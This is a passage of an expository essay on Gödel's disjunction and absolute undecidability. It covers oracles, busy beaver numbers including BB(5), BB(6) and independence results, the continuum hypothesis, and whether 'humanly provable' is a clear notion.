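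Copeland compares connecting a machine to an oracle with adding a new, independent axiom to a system. Both raise a problem of trust. If the count of halting programs is too high by one, the machine waits for ever for another program to halt. If it is too low by one, the machine stops too soon and declares that some program never halts when it does. The machine might discover that a count is too low by letting the remaining programs run, but it could never confirm that a count is correct. It would need some reason to believe the source, just as someone who uses a Gödel sentence needs a reason to believe that a system is consistent.

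A coin could act as such a source if it were biased in the right way. The 1956 theorem also covers biased coins, but only if a machine can compute the probability of heads. If the digits of that probability encoded the counts of halting programs, a machine could toss the coin very many times, estimate the digits, and solve halting problems with a small chance of error. Nobody knows of such a physical process or how to recognise one. If one existed and mathematicians learned from it, they might prove more than any isolated Turing machine could. But a machine with the right instruments could use it too, so the mathematicians' advantage would come from the source, not from anything special about the human mind.

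## Whether some problems are unsolvable for humans in principle

Without outside help, no machine can settle every halting question. People often infer from such results that some mathematical questions have answers that no human being could ever find. But this confuses two claims:

- For every mechanical method, there is a halting question that it fails to answer correctly.
- There is a mathematical question that no human method, present or future, could answer.

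The claim about mechanical methods is a theorem, but nobody has proved the claim about human methods. The second claim does not follow from the first, because each problem may be solvable by some method even if no single method solves them all.

Feferman (2006), in *Provenly Unprovable*, lists among the popular misconceptions about Gödel's work the belief that he found truths nobody can ever prove. A statement is absolutely undecidable only if no justified axioms would settle it. According to *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010), Gödel quickly pointed out that his original theorems gave no example of such a statement.

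### Families of questions and single questions

Post used the phrase "absolutely unsolvable" for the family of questions about whether a given normal system generates a given string. De Mol explains that "absolutely" refers to the conclusion Post drew from his thesis, that no finite process of any kind answers them all. The title of his 1941 account, *Absolutely Unsolvable Problems and Relatively Undecidable Propositions*, distinguishes such a family from individual propositions, which are undecidable only relative to some system.

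A problem is unsolvable in Post's sense if no machine answers it correctly. A single yes-or-no question cannot be unsolvable in this sense, because one machine can print "yes" and stop, another can print "no" and stop, and one of them is right, even if we don't know which. Gödel's second alternative, by contrast, requires a single Diophantine problem that people could neither prove nor refute from any axioms they could come to find evident.

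Turing relied on the same distinction in 1936 when he discussed the uncomputable sequence δ, whose figures record which machines print digits for ever. He allowed that people might be able to calculate as many of its figures as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". Copeland reads this as a cautious form of the optimism that Gödel shared with Hilbert.

The possibility that Turing left open is equivalent to the one Gödel believed in. For any Diophantine problem of Gödel's type, we can build a machine that goes through the choices of the parameters in turn, searches for a solution for each, and prints a digit when it finds one. The machine prints digits for ever if and only if every choice has a solution, so one figure of δ answers the problem. If people could establish every figure of δ, none of Gödel's problems would be absolutely unsolvable, and mechanism would be false by Gödel's disjunction.

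### The busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, illustrate the distinction. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states (the "conditions" in its table) and two symbols can take before halting, starting on a blank tape. Finitely many such machines exist for each n, so BB(n) is a definite whole number. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

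No machine can compute BB(n) for every n. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson explain that a machine that could do this could also settle every halting question. To find out whether an n-state machine ever halts, one would calculate BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. But each value is a single number, and people may be able to find it by methods that do not work for the next one.

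To prove that BB(n) = L, one must find an n-state machine that halts after L steps, and then show that every other n-state machine either halts within L steps or never halts. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody proved that this was the maximum until 2024. Xu, Yuen and Zimmermann (2025), with other members of a large online collaboration, describe the proof, which deals with 181,385,789 machines. They checked it with the proof assistant Coq. The proof established the first new busy beaver value in over forty years.

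The value of BB(6) is still unknown, but according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, it is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of 10s with that height gives 10↑↑10↑↑8, and a tower of 10s with this new height gives the full bound.

The main obstacle is proving whether particular machines halt, not the size of the number. A six-state machine known as Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody knows how to prove it. In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) counted 1,214 six-state machines that the collaboration had not yet settled.

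### Where standard set theory gives out

For larger numbers of states, we can prove that the standard axioms are not enough to determine BB(n). Suppose a machine with n states searches for a contradiction in standard set theory and halts if it finds one. If set theory proved the value of BB(n), it could also prove, by a finite though enormous calculation, that this machine is still running after BB(n) steps. It could then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that set theory is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) points out that such a system cannot prove any upper bound on BB(n) either.

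Yedidia and Aaronson's machine of 2016 had 7,910 states. Others have since built much smaller ones, partly by having the machines search for contradictions in simpler systems that are consistent if and only if standard set theory is. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the system behind a 230-state machine seems to have only one axiom scheme. The smallest machine listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced it on 21 October 2026, along with a computer-checked proof he wrote with the AI model Claude. If standard set theory is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215) or of any later busy beaver number.

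The smallest n for which standard set theory cannot prove the value of BB(n) lies somewhere between 6 and 215. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports Aaronson's conjecture that set theory cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that of BB(10). After the latest discoveries about six-state machines, Aaronson wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025) whether set theory might already fail to prove the value for 7, 8 or 9 states.

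This does not make BB(215) absolutely unknowable. Anyone who accepts that there is an inaccessible cardinal can prove that standard set theory is consistent, and so that Reshetnikov's machine never halts. They would still have to determine whether each of the other 215-state machines halts, and some of those cases may require stronger axioms.

The busy beaver numbers also give a concrete version of Gödel's disjunction. If people could prove the value of BB(n) for every n, no machine could match them, because a machine that listed everything they could prove would compute the busy beaver numbers, which is impossible. Otherwise, there is a smallest n for which nobody could prove the value of BB(n). Nobody could prove any later value either, since they could use it to work out the earlier ones.

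### Why nobody can point to a proven example

We cannot settle the question by proving that a particular statement of the form "p never halts" is absolutely undecidable. If p did halt, a finite calculation would show it, and the statement would not be undecidable. So a proof that the statement is absolutely undecidable would also prove that p never halts, which would decide the statement.

Some statements of this type may still be absolutely undecidable, but we could never be certain that any particular one is. Optimists cannot prove their view by solving problems either, because however many people solve, infinitely many remain. Both sides therefore have to rely on more general arguments.

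### The case for universal solvability

Hilbert declared that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know". The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had used the word in 1872 for questions he thought science would never answer. In 1900 Hilbert called his view a conviction that every mathematician shares but that nobody had yet proved. The conviction is sensible for someone starting work on a problem, since people who assume that a proof exists are more likely to keep looking for it, but its usefulness does not show that it is true.

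Gödel argued that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. He also told Wang that the parts of mathematics that people have developed completely are remarkably beautiful and perfect. His main example was the theory of Diophantine equations of the first degree, and of the second degree with two unknowns. Mathematicians had discovered unexpected laws that let them solve every problem of these kinds.

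The argument about irrationality is weak. It would be irrational to keep working on a question that one knew to be unanswerable, but nobody can know this about a statement of the form "p never halts". Asking a question without a guarantee of finding the answer is rational, and scientists do it all the time. The argument from successful theories is better, but its examples are not typical. Equations of the first and second degree have uniform methods of solution, but Diophantine equations in general do not. Complete success in the easier cases is therefore little evidence about the rest.

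Penrose also opposes mechanism but does not share Gödel's optimism. He allowed that people may not be able to solve every halting question, and Copeland complains that this concession gives up the premise the Gödelian argument needs.

The best evidence for universal solvability is that new axioms have settled old questions. In 1925 the Russian mathematician Nikolai Luzin discussed the sets of real numbers that one can get from simple sets by repeatedly taking projections and complements. He asked whether all these sets have a well-defined length, and wrote that nobody would ever know. The standard axioms do not settle the question, but in the 1980s Saharon Shelah and Hugh Woodin proved that the answer is yes if certain strong axioms of infinity are true.

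Luzin's prediction was wrong only if these axioms count as knowledge. *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (1999) reports considerable disagreement about what such results imply for Gödel's programme of settling open questions with new axioms. New axioms also have a less impressive record with statements about whole numbers, the kind that matter for Gödel's disjunction. The whole-number statements known to require axioms beyond standard set theory are mostly consistency statements, or statements that logicians constructed to require such axioms.

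### The case against

Human lifespans and brains are limited, so humanity will leave infinitely many questions unanswered. This does not make any question unsolvable in principle, since the idealised mathematician has unlimited time and memory. But more time may not be enough, because someone who cannot understand a concept may still not understand it after a thousand years.

The busy beaver numbers give some idea of how much insight humans would need to solve every problem. If mathematicians prove the value of BB(n) in a consistent formal system, then any machine that searches that system for a contradiction must have more than n states, because otherwise the system could prove its own consistency. To prove the values for larger and larger n, mathematicians would therefore have to accept systems whose descriptions grow without limit. They could write down the axioms with enough paper, but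 they would also need a reason to believe each new one.

Gödel would answer that our understanding may grow without limit too. That is possible, but nobody has given an argument that people will always find the axiom they need, or recognise it as true. That seems to me a lot to expect of a species whose abilities developed for other purposes.

Even if mathematicians find suitable axioms, they may not agree on them. The best-known example is the *continuum hypothesis*, which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878. It states that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as there are whole numbers or as many as there are real numbers. Gödel proved in the late 1930s that standard set theory, if consistent, cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that the theory cannot prove the hypothesis either.

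In 1947 Gödel hoped that new axioms, mainly axioms of infinity, would decide the continuum hypothesis. The usual axioms of infinity are compatible with either answer. Set theorists have proposed other axioms, some of which imply that the hypothesis is true and others that it is false, and each has serious supporters. Feferman thought the question was too vague to have an answer.

### Why the continuum hypothesis is a different kind of problem

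The continuum hypothesis is at most indirect evidence for Gödel's second alternative, which is about whole numbers. The hypothesis is about all sets of real numbers, and people can reasonably doubt whether "all sets of real numbers" has a single definite meaning. Cohen's method adds new sets of whole numbers to a universe of sets, and the hypothesis can come out true or false depending on which sets one adds.

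Adding sets in this way never changes which Diophantine equations have solutions, because the whole numbers and their sums and products stay the same. The hypothesis also does not help to prove anything about these equations. BusyBeaverWiki cites a theorem by Joseph Shoenfield which implies that the axiom of choice does not affect which machines set theory can prove never halt. Similar reasoning shows that standard set theory proves the same statements of arithmetic whether one adds the continuum hypothesis, its negation or neither.

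Someone can therefore believe that the continuum hypothesis has no answer and still think that every Diophantine problem has one. If the hypothesis is neither true nor false, there is no truth about it for us to miss. It is much harder to argue that the question of whether Antihydra halts has no answer, because the machine either halts at some step or does not. The dispute over the continuum hypothesis still suggests that mathematicians may not always agree on new axioms, including ones they need for questions about whole numbers.

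### Whether "humanly provable" is clear enough

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about what an idealised human could prove. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, argues that there is no such fact. He quotes Feferman's remark that hardly any mathematicians would "ascribe mathematical clarity to the concept of 'the human mind'", and cites similar doubts from Boolos and the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He also cites the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who questions whether anyone can say precisely which human limitations the idealisation removes.

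What counts as "humanly provable" depends partly on how far we idealise the mathematician. Extra time and paper seem harmless, but a larger brain might let them grasp concepts that no actual person could. It is also unclear whose standards should count. Avron notes that Gödel freely used completed infinite collections in his proofs, while almost all mathematicians from the ancient Greeks to Gauss rejected them. If two equally able mathematicians disagree about whether an axiom is evident, we have to decide whether its consequences are humanly provable. Avron concludes that "humanly provable" does not pick out a definite set of statements, so Gödel was not entitled to call his disjunction a mathematically established fact.

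The best reply is that the disjunction holds however one makes "humanly provable" precise. Suppose the phrase refers to any definite set of true arithmetical statements. If a machine lists exactly this set, the set omits some truth of arithmetic, because no machine lists exactly those truths. So either no machine lists exactly this set or some truths lie outside it. Similarly, a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, wherever one draws the line. Cheng also answers the charge of vagueness by citing precise versions of the disjunction that logicians have proved.

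This reply defends the disjunction as a whole but not either half on its own. If "humanly provable" means provable from the axioms that set theorists accept today, a machine can list everything humanly provable, and humans cannot solve some Diophantine problems. If it means provable from whatever any future mathematicians could come to find evident, we do not know which half is true. So each half may lack a definite truth value until someone specifies the idealisation.

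But the reply works for any set of truths, so it cannot show anything special about human beings. Avron observes that the same reasoning gives an equally valid disjunction about, for example, everything provable in some sound formal system.

The vagueness does not affect problems that people actually solve. If someone proves tomorrow that Antihydra runs for ever, its halting question is humanly solvable on any reasonable definition. Only the claim that nobody could ever find a proof depends on how far the definition idealises human abilities.
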